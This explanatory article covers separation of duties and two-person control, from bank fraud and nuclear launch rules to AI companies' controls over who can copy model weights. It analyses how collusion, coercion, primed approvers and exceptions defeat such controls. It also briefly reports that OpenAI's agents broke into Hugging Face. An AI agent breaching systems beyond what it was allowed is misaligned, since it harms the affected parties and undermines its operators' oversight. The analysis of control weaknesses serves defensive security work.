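# Separation of duties and the two-person rule

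## What is separation of duties, and how does it work?

Separation of duties is the practice of dividing a task among people so that no one person can complete it alone. Accountants also call it segregation of duties. Banks and other companies use it to prevent fraud, the US armed forces apply a strict version of it to nuclear weapons, and some AI companies now use it to protect model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. In each case the threat is an insider, someone with authorised access who could misuse it. Locks and passwords offer little protection against insiders, because insiders need access to do their jobs.

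The principle takes two forms. In one, functional separation, different people carry out successive steps of a process. Ross Anderson, in *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020), a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, gives company purchasing as the classic example. A line manager decides to buy something, a purchasing clerk raises the order, and a store clerk records the arrival of the goods. An accounts clerk compares the invoice with the order and the store's receipt and makes out a cheque, which the accounts manager signs. In general, one person authorises, another holds the asset, another records what happened, and another checks the record against the cash or goods actually there. If a manager invents a purchase from a friend's company, the fraud will fail when nothing arrives at the store, unless the store clerk is in on it. *Segregation of duties*, guidance from New Zealand's Serious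 Fraud Office, applies the same idea to single permissions: an employee who can create a supplier's record cannot also process invoices, and an employee who ordered goods cannot confirm their delivery.

The other form is two-person control, in which two authorised people must take part in the same act. Banks call it dual control. Anderson's civilian example is the letter of guarantee, in which bank A promises to cover a loan that bank B has made. Guarantees attract fraud because bank B supervises the borrower's account while bank A's money is at risk. A crook who obtains a guarantee corruptly can plunder the loan, and bank A finds out only when the borrower defaults. Anderson advises that no single manager should be able to issue a guarantee.

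Which form to use depends largely on how soon someone would notice a wrong act and whether anyone could undo it. Bank cashiers can easily take cash, so the bank counts the money every day before they go home, and the near certainty of being caught is mainly what deters them. A second person at the moment of action makes sense when a wrong act may stay hidden for years, as with a bad guarantee, or when nobody can reverse it, as with a nuclear launch, even though a launch is obvious at once.

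Both forms differ from least privilege, the rule that each employee or computer account should have only the access that the job requires. Least privilege still allows one person to have every permission needed to commit fraud, if the job requires them all. For example, a clerk whose job is to approve travel claims and print the cheques needs both permissions, so the arrangement satisfies least privilege, but the clerk can still invent a claim and pay it. Separation of duties would give approval to one person and cheque printing to another.

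### Barings Bank

The collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, is a well-documented case of what can happen without functional separation. Nick Leeson joined the bank's futures subsidiary in Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader. Barings allowed him to trade on small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, buying on one and selling on the other, which carries little risk if the two sides match. Leeson instead took large one-way positions on Japanese shares and bonds. A trading firm would normally expect this to be noticed by its back office, the staff who confirm, settle and record the traders' deals, but Leeson also ran the back office in Singapore.

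The Board of Banking Supervision's official inquiry, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), went before Parliament on 18 July 1995. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that the inquiry found Leeson had traded without authority, then altered the number and details of the transactions and put the losses in secret accounts. According to The Herald, he kept the account that became famous, 88888, out of the reports to London. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, gave Parliament the inquiry's figures (Hansard, 1995). The cumulative loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and stood at £827 million after the collapse in late February 1995. Closing out the positions brought the total to £927 million, against group capital of roughly £350 million.

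Leeson's two jobs were dangerous together because he could lose money as a trader and hide the losses as back-office manager. A trader who does not control the books can still lose a great deal of money, but will struggle to hide it for two and a half years. A back-office manager can falsify records, but one who cannot trade has no trading losses of their own to conceal. Other people worked in the Singapore back office, but they answered to Leeson, so having more staff gave no protection.

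Barings' own internal auditors recommended in August 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, but management failed to act. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, Barings might have survived the losses if it had found them at the end of that year. Still, the case doesn't prove that splitting the two jobs would have been enough. London sent money to Singapore without checking the requests against any known trading position, and never asked why it was apparently lending clients more than £300 million against £31 million of collateral. The Singapore auditors, Coopers and Lybrand, called the subsidiary's controls satisfactory. A new back-office manager would have had to report problems to people who were already ignoring several warning signs.

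### Origins, and the move into computing

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, traces the practice back well before the Cold War missile launch keys that security writers sometimes give as its origin. In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway was carrying gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, each of which needed a different key. Thieves with help inside the company copied both keys. On 13 September 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association, worried mainly about lawsuits from customers who rented safe-deposit boxes, recommended that two people be present whenever a vault was opened or closed, and that a company never keep a key to a box it had rented out. By 1914 one such company was telling a court that its normal practice was to use boxes that opened only when the customer and the company acted together. A 1987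 paper by David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, an accountant at Ernst & Whinney, brought the principle into the theory of computer security. It compared military and commercial policies for protecting data. Specialists met that October to respond to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

Clark and Wilson's model is designed more to keep records correct than to control who can read them. Users can change protected data only by running approved procedures, each of which must leave the data consistent. A payment, for instance, must debit one account by exactly the amount it credits to another. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data, and records every action in a log that users can add to but not alter. To enforce separation of duties, the list must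 not allow any one user to carry out a whole transaction.

A fixed list can be too restrictive for a small office, where the same clerk may need to prepare payment vouchers on some days and issue cheques on others. Such an office needs to ensure that no clerk issues the cheque for a voucher they prepared, so the software must record who did what to each voucher. Two-person control also requires a record, because the software must hold a payment that one manager has approved until a second manager approves it.

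Anderson notes two gaps. The first is that the model requires "an appropriate separation-of-duty policy" but doesn't specify what makes a policy appropriate. The second is that in real accounting systems, the separation may exist only in the user interface, so technical staff with a database editor can change the underlying figures at will. These staff can therefore act alone where other users need a second person.

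### The nuclear two-person rule

The US rules for nuclear weapons show how many supporting rules two-person control needs before a second person adds real protection. They start with the no-lone zone, an area where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical component. Under a US Air Force instruction of April 2013, a violation occurs as soon as a lone individual there has the opportunity to tamper, and no proof of tampering is needed. A summary in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* gives one exception, for an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of the weapon, and adds that war exercises do not count as emergencies. The US Air Force later merged this instruction into a broader one.

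Next come the people. The 2013 text set five conditions for each member of the team:

1. The member holds certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, the military's screening scheme for nuclear duties.
2. The member knows the nuclear safety and security requirements of the task.
3. The member can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure.
4. The member has completed the required training.
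5. The member's superiors have designated that person for the task.

The third condition, that each person can recognize a wrong act, matters most. If a technician fits the wrong component to a warhead while a guard who has never seen the inside of one watches, the guard won't notice the mistake. Two people are present, but at most one has checked the work. A rule that required only two signatures would be much easier to meet, but it wouldn't ensure that the second person could catch an error. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US handbook on nuclear matters, therefore requires both people to be "task-knowledgeable" and each to be capable of spotting a wrong act in the work at hand.

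Software can force the second person to engage with the task. Pedersen describes ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), a system by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh. Two administrators each make a change on their own copy of a machine, and the system accepts it only if the results match, so neither can simply approve the other's work. When the researchers asked users to plant a back door, a hidden way into the machine, each user planted a different one and the system detected every change. The system would have accepted a back door if two administrators had agreed to plant the same one. The method also doubles the labour of every change.

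In the reliability screening behind the first condition, candidates go through a security investigation and a medical evaluation. Officials review their personnel files, verify their professional qualifications and interview them, partly to give them a chance to disclose anything that bears on the decision. A certifying official then judges their overall reliability. The evaluation is repeated for as long as they hold the post, and those who fall short lose their nuclear duties. The two-person rule protects against one person being wrongly certified as reliable.

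Missile launch controls physically enforce the two-person rule. *Two-man rule*, a short primer by Wellerstein (2018), explains that launching a Titan II missile required two keys to be turned at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. But two officers could still agree to launch without authorisation, perhaps because they shared a grievance or misunderstanding. So missile crews also need a launch code, which is sent to them from outside once the president has authorised use.

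A permissive action link does a similar job on the weapon. This device, built into the weapon system or attached to it, prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. One group guards or carries the weapon and a different group holds the code, which adds functional separation between custody and authority to two-person control.

In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy ordered these devices for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The order was based on a memorandum of 29 May 1962 by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes the fears behind it. Allied governments might seize the weapons in a crisis, since only token American guards protected them. At one German airfield, the only visible sign of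 US control over a loaded aircraft was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. An American commander under pressure might decide that Washington would approve of using the weapons if it knew how bad things were. An officer might also lose his mind, which was one of Wiesner's main worries, although officials presented the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners. Anderson describes the order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but it is dated 6 June 1962, four months before the crisis.

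Installation was slow, and twenty years later about half the US warheads in Europe still had four-digit code locks. Anderson reports that Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, has said Strategic Air Command kept the code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977; others say this was a different, less important code. Dual control now applies at every level below the president, who alone can order the use of the weapons.

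### Threshold schemes

If every keyholder must take part, one missing person can prevent the others from acting. From the late 1970s, American planners feared that a Soviet strike on the national leadership would leave the nuclear arsenal intact but unusable, because nobody alive could release the codes. They wanted a backup that would let various combinations of surviving officials or commanders act together.

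Cutting the code into pieces is a poor way to do this. Suppose a code has twelve digits and two officers hold six each. A corrupt officer would only have to guess the other six, which leaves a million possibilities instead of a trillion. And if either officer dies, the full code is lost.

In a threshold scheme, any k of n holders can act together, but fewer than k cannot. Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently found ways to do this for secret codes in 1979. When k is two, Shamir's method makes the secret the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret, but one holder can't, because many lines pass through a single point.

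A small case shows how it works. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that after every step one keeps only the remainder on division by 11, so every number lies between 0 and 10. Let the secret be 7. A dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 10, say 3, and so obtains

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, which reduce to 10, 2 and 5. The three holders therefore receive the shares (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5).

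The first two holders calculate the slope of their line as (2 − 10)/(2 − 1) = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They subtract the slope once to move from x = 1 to x = 0, which gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third holders get a slope of 5 − 2 = 3 and subtract it twice to move from x = 2 to x = 0, which gives 2 − 6 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. The first and third holders get a slope of (5 − 10)/(3 − 1) = −5/2. Since −5 is 6 modulo 11, the slope is 6/2 = 3, and the secret is again 7.

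One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9; and each of the eleven possible secrets likewise matches exactly one slope. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, the share makes no secret more likely than another, and more computing power would not help. Real systems use enormous numbers in place of 11, so that guessing is impractical too.

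For a threshold of three, the dealer replaces the line with a quadratic curve, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of k needs a polynomial of degree k − 1. Blakley's version uses planes and higher-dimensional spaces, and Anderson uses this geometry to show how ranks can carry different weight. In the example, the dealer puts the secret on a line and gives each cabinet minister a point on that line, then places the line in a random plane and gives each general a point on the plane. Two ministers can recover the secret, as can three generals or one minister with two generals. Pedersen describes a civilian use at ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. ICANN has divided a recovery key for the system that authenticates those names among volunteers, and at least five of them must take part to recover it.

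Secret sharing requires only that enough holders combine their shares, whether or not they understand what they are releasing. Once they do, the whole secret exists in one place, and whoever controls that place has it. Threshold signature schemes, a later development, avoid this by letting the holders jointly sign an instruction without assembling the key.

Adding a spare holder to a two-person rule makes absence less likely to block action, but it also reduces security. Suppose that each holder is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others. Under a two-of-two rule, both must be present, so absence blocks action 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as with a single keyholder. Under a two-of-three rule, absence blocks action only when at least two holders are missing, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. But if each holder independently has a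 1% chance of being corrupt, the probability that two corrupt holders can act together rises from 0.01% under two-of-two to about 0.03% under two-of-three, because there are three possible pairs. A three-of-five rule improves both availability and security, but requires three people for every act.

| Rule | Absence blocks action | Enough corrupt holders for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 1% |
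| Two of two | 19% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.001% |

For most purposes, requiring two of three holders seems better than requiring two of two, because it is blocked about a seventh as often and misuse is still more than thirty times less likely than with one person. However, spare holders need watching. Anderson warns that when a commander dies, the deputy must not inherit both halves of a key, and that a bank's rules for delegating authority can similarly give one person both approvals.

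All these figures come from multiplying one person's chance of corruption by another's, which is valid only if the two are independent. Collusion, coercion and a shared boss like Leeson all break that independence. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single cause corrupts every holder at once, the probability of misuse is about 0.11% under two-of-two and 0.13% under two-of-three, and even three-of-five cannot bring it below 0.1%.

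## Does it prevent harm, and how is it defeated?

Nobody can count the crimes that separation of duties has prevented, because someone who gives up on a fraud rarely leaves a record of it. Researchers have instead compared companies that have strong controls with those that have weak ones, and studied how carefully people check each other's work.

### Fraud in companies

Since 2004, larger American public companies have needed an outside auditor's opinion each year on their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep their accounts accurate. An auditor who finds a serious gap reports a "material weakness". In *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015) tested whether fraud tends to follow such reports. They took 14,093 annual opinions from 2004 to 2007, of which 1,488 reported a weakness, and looked for frauds revealed within the next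 three years. They counted a case as fraud if the government alleged intentional misconduct or the company settled a shareholder lawsuit over false accounts.

They found 127 frauds, 36 of which followed a reported weakness. After adjusting for company size, losses, mergers and other differences, they estimated that a weakness raised the chance of a later fraud revelation by 1.24 percentage points, when the average was 1.6%. That is an increase of about 78%. A press release on the published version, the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been* (2017), puts it at 80 or 90%. The gap was wider when the researchers paired companies that had a weakness with similar companies that had never reported one: 2.49% against 0.92%, or 35 cases against 13. Still, more than 97% of the weakness reports in that comparison had no fraud revelation after them. (The press release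 gives a much higher rate of fraud after weakness reports, 127 in about 1,500, but 127 is the total number of frauds.)

The link between reported weaknesses and revealed fraud held when the researchers dropped the three legal complaints, out of 36, that mentioned the weakness. It also held when they adjusted for unusually high audit fees, a sign of extra auditing. This suggests that reporting a weakness does more than make fraud easier to discover by alerting lawyers or prompting closer audits. Weaknesses also predicted only frauds already under way. If the link arose because careless managers both tolerate weak controls and commit fraud, weaknesses should predict frauds that begin later too. Together, these results suggest that weak controls give managers an opportunity to commit fraud. It is harder to explain why companies that reported a weakness again the following year were no more likely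 to have a fraud revealed than companies that had apparently fixed theirs.

The link came entirely from company-wide weaknesses, such as poorly trained accounting staff, an inadequate internal audit department or loose control of subsidiaries (Barings' problem in Singapore). Weaknesses confined to particular accounts or processes showed no link. Donelson and colleagues don't include separation of duties in their eight kinds of company-wide weakness, so a company whose only reported fault was poor separation would have been counted among those with account or process weaknesses. The absence of a link for that group might suggest that separation does nothing to prevent fraud.

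The study can't support that conclusion. Its estimate for the process group is consistent with anything from about 60% lower odds of fraud to more than double the odds, and the group mixes separation of duties with many unrelated faults. Of the 127 cases, 115 named the chief executive or the chief financial officer. Dividing purchasing among several clerks won't stop a chief executive who can tell all of them to record a false sale. The study therefore provides some evidence about fraud by top executives, but very little about fraud by a clerk who pays invented invoices.

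The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys fraud by staff at every level. According to the accounting firm PBMares, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries that investigators closed between January 2024 and September 2025. *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), the copy on the site of ACFE's Mexican chapter, gives a median loss of $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more took part. It attributes more than half of the frauds to missing controls or to someone overriding existing ones. The previous edition, ACFE's *2024 report to the nations* (2024), attributed 32% of frauds to missing controls and 19% to overrides. More of the same control might not have helped in the override cases, because somebody had got round the control already in place.

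Frauds involving collusion could cause larger losses simply because large thefts need more people, even if separation of duties did nothing. The losses therefore don't show that collusion makes fraud more expensive, or that separation stops people from stealing alone. The survey includes only frauds that someone discovered, so it leaves out any company where a control stopped fraud altogether. Once a fraud is discovered, an investigator can nearly always name a control that would have stopped it.

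Companies with strong controls also differ from others in ways that affect their losses. Another accounting firm, Porte Brown, summarises the 2026 survey in *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Median losses were 50% lower at organisations with a formal code of conduct, the same difference as for surprise audits. A code of conduct seems unlikely to halve losses by itself. More likely, well-run organisations tend to have one and also catch thieves sooner.

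### Does the second person notice?

Hospitals offer a more direct test because observers can watch the second person work. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a child receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses two nurses had checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

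Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of those checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the first nurse "primed" the second by sharing information that could influence the check, as when one nurse announces the dose and asks the other to confirm it. Where policy required double-checking, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check than without, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so there may have been no benefit. The 36 independent checks were too few to show how well independent checking works.

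The second check was optional for the other 1,577 doses. Nurses chose to do one for 416 of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps people check more attentively when they have a reason to want a second opinion, or more careful nurses may ask for one more often. The checks took 6.4 minutes each on average, or 107 hours of work per thousand doses.

Other studies also give little reason for confidence in routine checks. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses' double-checks stopped none of the 29 errors that were already present when they checked. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the step that was wrong without noticing the error. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one, partly because most of the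 studies hadn't established whether the checks were independent. A 2026 review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, lists reasons nurses skip checks or do them badly, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

All these studies concern honest mistakes. A dishonest employee could prime a colleague deliberately, so a routine check is probably even less likely to catch sabotage than error. But a colleague's presence may deter sabotage, an effect that research on medication errors can't measure.

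Adding people can also make each of them less careful. When American officials were putting more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire because guards, unlike spare machine parts, affect one another. Each new guard might be working for the attackers, and one traitor may be able to disable the whole force. Guards may also relax because others are watching, which Sagan calls social shirking. And managers who feel safer may take more risks.

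Sagan illustrated shirking with invented numbers. One guard alone is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards stop it 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time, compared with about 94% if neither shirked. Five guards stop it only 56% of the time, which is worse than one guard alone, and six guards never stop it.

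Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the collapse depends on subtracting a fixed amount for each new guard. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, five guards stop about 92% of attacks, and adding more lowers the figure only slowly. Bunn noted that no public data showed which version was closer to the truth, and proposed collecting some from mock attacks. He added that a very small guard force may not have enough people to run a two-person rule at all. A later simulation, Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008), supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but its results also depend on its assumptions. In both Sagan's version and Bunn's, two guards are better than one, though the second adds less than simple multiplication would suggest.

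One way to stop the second person from relaxing is to have them redo the work from scratch, as the ISE-T system does with changes to a computer. Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, in *Two-Person Control Administration*, tested it on nine experienced computer users. Each worked alone on eleven tasks. One was to plant a back door, and the other ten were harmless, such as installing a program, changing the machine's name or scheduling a daily task. The researchers then compared the users' results.

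The comparison caught every back door, which is encouraging but not very surprising, because an honest partner would not have planted one and so the two copies would differ. The results on false alarms are more useful. Two of the ten harmless tasks also failed to match, one because the software generated a random security key that was different on every machine, and the other because the instructions were loose enough for people to edit a settings file in different ways.

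False alarms matter because ISE-T shows both administrators where their results differ and lets them try again. A dishonest administrator could claim that the other had missed a step and persuade them to copy the back door. The researchers didn't test this, or the case where both administrators agree on a back door beforehand. They suggested a cheaper version in which one administrator works alone and an auditor reviews the recorded changes later, but a back door would then stay open until the auditor found it.

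### Collusion and coercion

Even a careful second person offers no protection if they agree to help with a crime or are forced to. The Brink's-Mat robbery of 26 November 1983 involved both collusion and coercion. The company stored gold, cash and gems in a warehouse vault near Heathrow Airport that took several keys and combinations to open. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Brink's-Mat Robbery*, a gang paid one of the guards, Tony Black, to let them in through a back door soon after 6:30 in the morning.

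Black couldn't open the vault himself, but he could tell the gang which two guards had the keys and combinations. The robbers tied up both men, put hoods over their heads and poured petrol on them, World History Encyclopedia recounts. They left with three tons of gold. Black later turned informer, which led to the early arrest of one of the leaders, Micky McAvoy, according to The Guardian.

So the gang bribed one man and terrorised two others. Dividing access to the vault meant that Black couldn't rob it alone, but it did little against armed men, because both keyholders were in the same building on the same shift and could be threatened together. Separating the keyholders doesn't always help either. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the theft of £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004. Two managers were needed to open that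 vault, and the thieves reportedly took both men's families hostage. (Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.) Background checks don't prevent this, since loyal employees also want to protect their families. It would help more if the second approval came from someone the attackers couldn't find or reach, as the launch code does for missile crews.

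Voluntary collusion is not rare either. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries with weapons-usable material, no expert rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

Suppose a plotter needs one accomplice and has 49 colleagues, each with a 1% chance of agreeing. The chance that all 49 would refuse is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61%, so there is a 39% chance that at least one would agree. If the plotter could ask everyone and face no consequences when someone refused, the two-person rule would fail 39% of the time.

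Now suppose that half of those who refuse report the approach, and that one report ends the plot. Each time the plotter asks someone, there is a 1% chance of agreement, a 49.5% chance of a refusal and a report, and a 49.5% chance of a refusal and silence, after which the plotter can try again. The chance of finding a partner before anyone reports is

0.01 × (1 + 0.495 + 0.495² + …) ≈ 0.01 / 0.505 ≈ 2%.

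| Share of refusers who report | Plotter finds a partner first |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

In this example, the second key reduces a determined plotter's chance of success from 100% to 39%, and reporting reduces it further to 2%. Reporting therefore matters at least as much as the second key, but it depends on the key to make the plotter ask someone for help. Even if only one refuser in ten reports, the plotter's chance falls to 9%. Without any reporting, better screening that halved the share of willing colleagues would only reduce it to 22%. Limiting who can act as the second person also helps. If only three colleagues are eligible, the chance that any of them is willing is about 3%.

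Real plotters choose whom to ask. They may approach a close friend or someone with the same grievance, and they can hint before asking outright. If a plotter can identify a colleague who is 20% likely to agree, the chance of success is at least 20%, however diligently everyone else reports. The model also leaves out coercion, where the victim may be too frightened to report it.

It is also doubtful that half of those who refuse would report the invitation. Bunn and Sagan cite research showing that people underreport warning signs about their colleagues. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% had already worried a supervisor or colleague, and their organisations had ignored the signs. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemeni authorities arrested in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, had earlier worked at five American nuclear plants. He had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels"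 and warned some of them to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. An explicit invitation to commit a crime is harder to ignore than such remarks, but the recipient may still fear retaliation or not want to ruin a friend's career.

### The two-person cockpit rule

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and the captain could not get back in. Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit throughout a flight. In practice, a flight attendant would enter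 whenever a pilot left. US airlines already did this.

A flight attendant can open the door for the returning pilot, which might have saved Flight 9525. But few attendants could tell a dangerous control input from a routine one, so the arrangement would not meet the nuclear rule's requirement that each person be able to recognise a wrong act. An attendant might also be unable to stop a pilot who used force.

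Pilots' unions objected that the second person adds risks. The rule gives more people access to the controls, and attendants go through less screening than pilots. Each swap also keeps the door open longer, and a hijacker in the cabin could watch for that moment. Sagan raised a similar worry about extra guards. These risks are hard to weigh against the benefit, because pilots so rarely crash airliners on purpose that no airline could measure the rule's effect.

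In 2016 the European agency replaced its recommendation with advice that each airline assess the risks and decide for itself. Lufthansa and its subsidiaries, including Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017. American airlines still keep a second person in the cockpit. European regulators have since focused more on the pilots. French investigators found that doctors who knew Lubitz was mentally ill had not alerted the aviation authorities. Since 2021, European rules have required airlines to have pilots psychologically assessed before they start flying passengers, and to offer them a confidential support programme.

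## How do AI companies use it to protect their models?

An insider at an AI company could copy the model weights, and whoever received them could then run the model without the developer's safeguards. An insider could also change how the model behaves for its users, for instance by rewriting its standing instructions. Nobody can take back a stolen copy, so a second person is most useful before the copying starts. A company can reverse a bad instruction within minutes of noticing it, but many people may have used the model by then.

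### Copying the weights

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 security controls it added. One is two-party control over access to the model's weights. An employee who needs access must give a justification and log in with a physical security key, a small device that proves who they are. A second party must approve the request when the employee makes it, and the access expires automatically after a limited time.

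These steps mainly protect against an attacker who has taken over one employee's account. A stolen password is useless without the device. An attacker who also has the device still needs someone else to approve a request, and because access expires, most accounts have no access to steal at any given moment. By February 2026, Anthropic had added related restrictions, which it described in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and employees with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

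Two colluding employees can defeat the control, although one must first find a willing colleague without being reported. Careless approval is probably a more common problem. The requester supplies the justification and so may sway the approver, much as the nurses in the hospital study "primed" their colleagues. An approver who sees many routine requests may also stop reading them closely.

Under Anthropic's published description, the second party approves an employee's access but not what the employee then does with it. The employee could apparently work alone until the access expires, whereas in a nuclear no-lone zone the second person stays and watches until the work is finished. Anthropic hasn't described how it chooses approvers or how long access lasts, and either could make a large difference.

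In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Any large company will have some exceptions, for emergencies or for old software that can't handle approvals. But an engineer whose account bypasses two-party control can act alone. Anthropic didn't say how many exceptions it had, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters.

Limits on outgoing data help with several of these gaps. Anthropic explained in a summary of the new protections that it restricts how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, which works because the weights are so large. If the weights took up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the company capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, giving the security team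 a much better chance of noticing. The cap would do little to protect small files, since a five-megabyte file of passwords would still get out in four seconds.

The cap doesn't depend on the approver being honest or attentive, because two employees who approve each other's requests still have to move terabytes of data past it. The protection is incomplete because someone with physical access might carry the data out on a drive, and because some route has to allow large transfers so the company can send weights to the cloud providers that run its models. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected to reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

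### RAND's advice, and what OpenAI and Google have published

Much of the industry's vocabulary for this problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. The report set out five security levels, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the one before. A RAND newsletter summarised what companies could do right away: reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights, set up insider threat programmes, and hire outsiders to simulate attacks. Authorising fewer people helps, but each person who still has access can act alone.

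RAND's newer guidance has a similar limit, at least in its basic tier. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers safeguards for each phase of an AI system's life. The design-phase controls in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* include least privilege, multi-factor authentication, restrictions on who may start or modify training, and teaching staff how to report incidents, but not approval by a second person. An engineer whose job requires access to the weights could satisfy them all and still copy the weights alone. However, these are baseline measures for AI systems of any kind, and a company guarding one of the most capable models would presumably need more.

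OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a control much like Anthropic's a year earlier. Employees request access through an internal service called AccessManager. Access to storage that contains model weights requires "multi-party approval" and expires unless the employee renews it. OpenAI also blocks outgoing traffic except to an approved list of destinations, whereas Anthropic's cap limits how fast data can leave. According to the post, research sometimes requires exceptions, and other controls compensate for them.

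OpenAI's more recent documents contain less detail. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, mentions multi-party approval once, as an example of the access controls that protect unreleased weights. It doesn't specify how many people must approve, who they are, or which exceptions exist. In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation of research systems, more monitoring and fewer standing privileges, but didn't mention a second approver. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* do require suppliers to apply separation of duties when they decide which staff can use which systems.

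Google has committed to less on this point. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. For models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second security level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced outside groups. Google's examples include dedicated insider risk teams, background checks and a review of training data for signs of tampering, but not approval by a second person.

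Google's framework comes closer to a two-person rule at the next level, which may include measures "to prevent unilateral access". Google recommends that level for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. It also considers baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient for now against insiders who might misuse a model's dangerous capabilities.

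Google's framework doesn't commit it to requiring a second approver at Level 2+, and the wording "may include" is not a firm commitment at Level 3 either. This doesn't mean that one Google employee could steal the weights of Gemini. Google notes that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, and given its long experience of protecting customer data, it may well require a second approver already.

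Even excellent control over weights would leave much of a company's valuable knowledge exposed. According to a later RAND report, weights can be kept in one secure place, whereas insights about how to build models are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An employee who remembers how a model was trained can take that knowledge to a new job without anyone's approval.

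### Who counts as a "sophisticated insider"?

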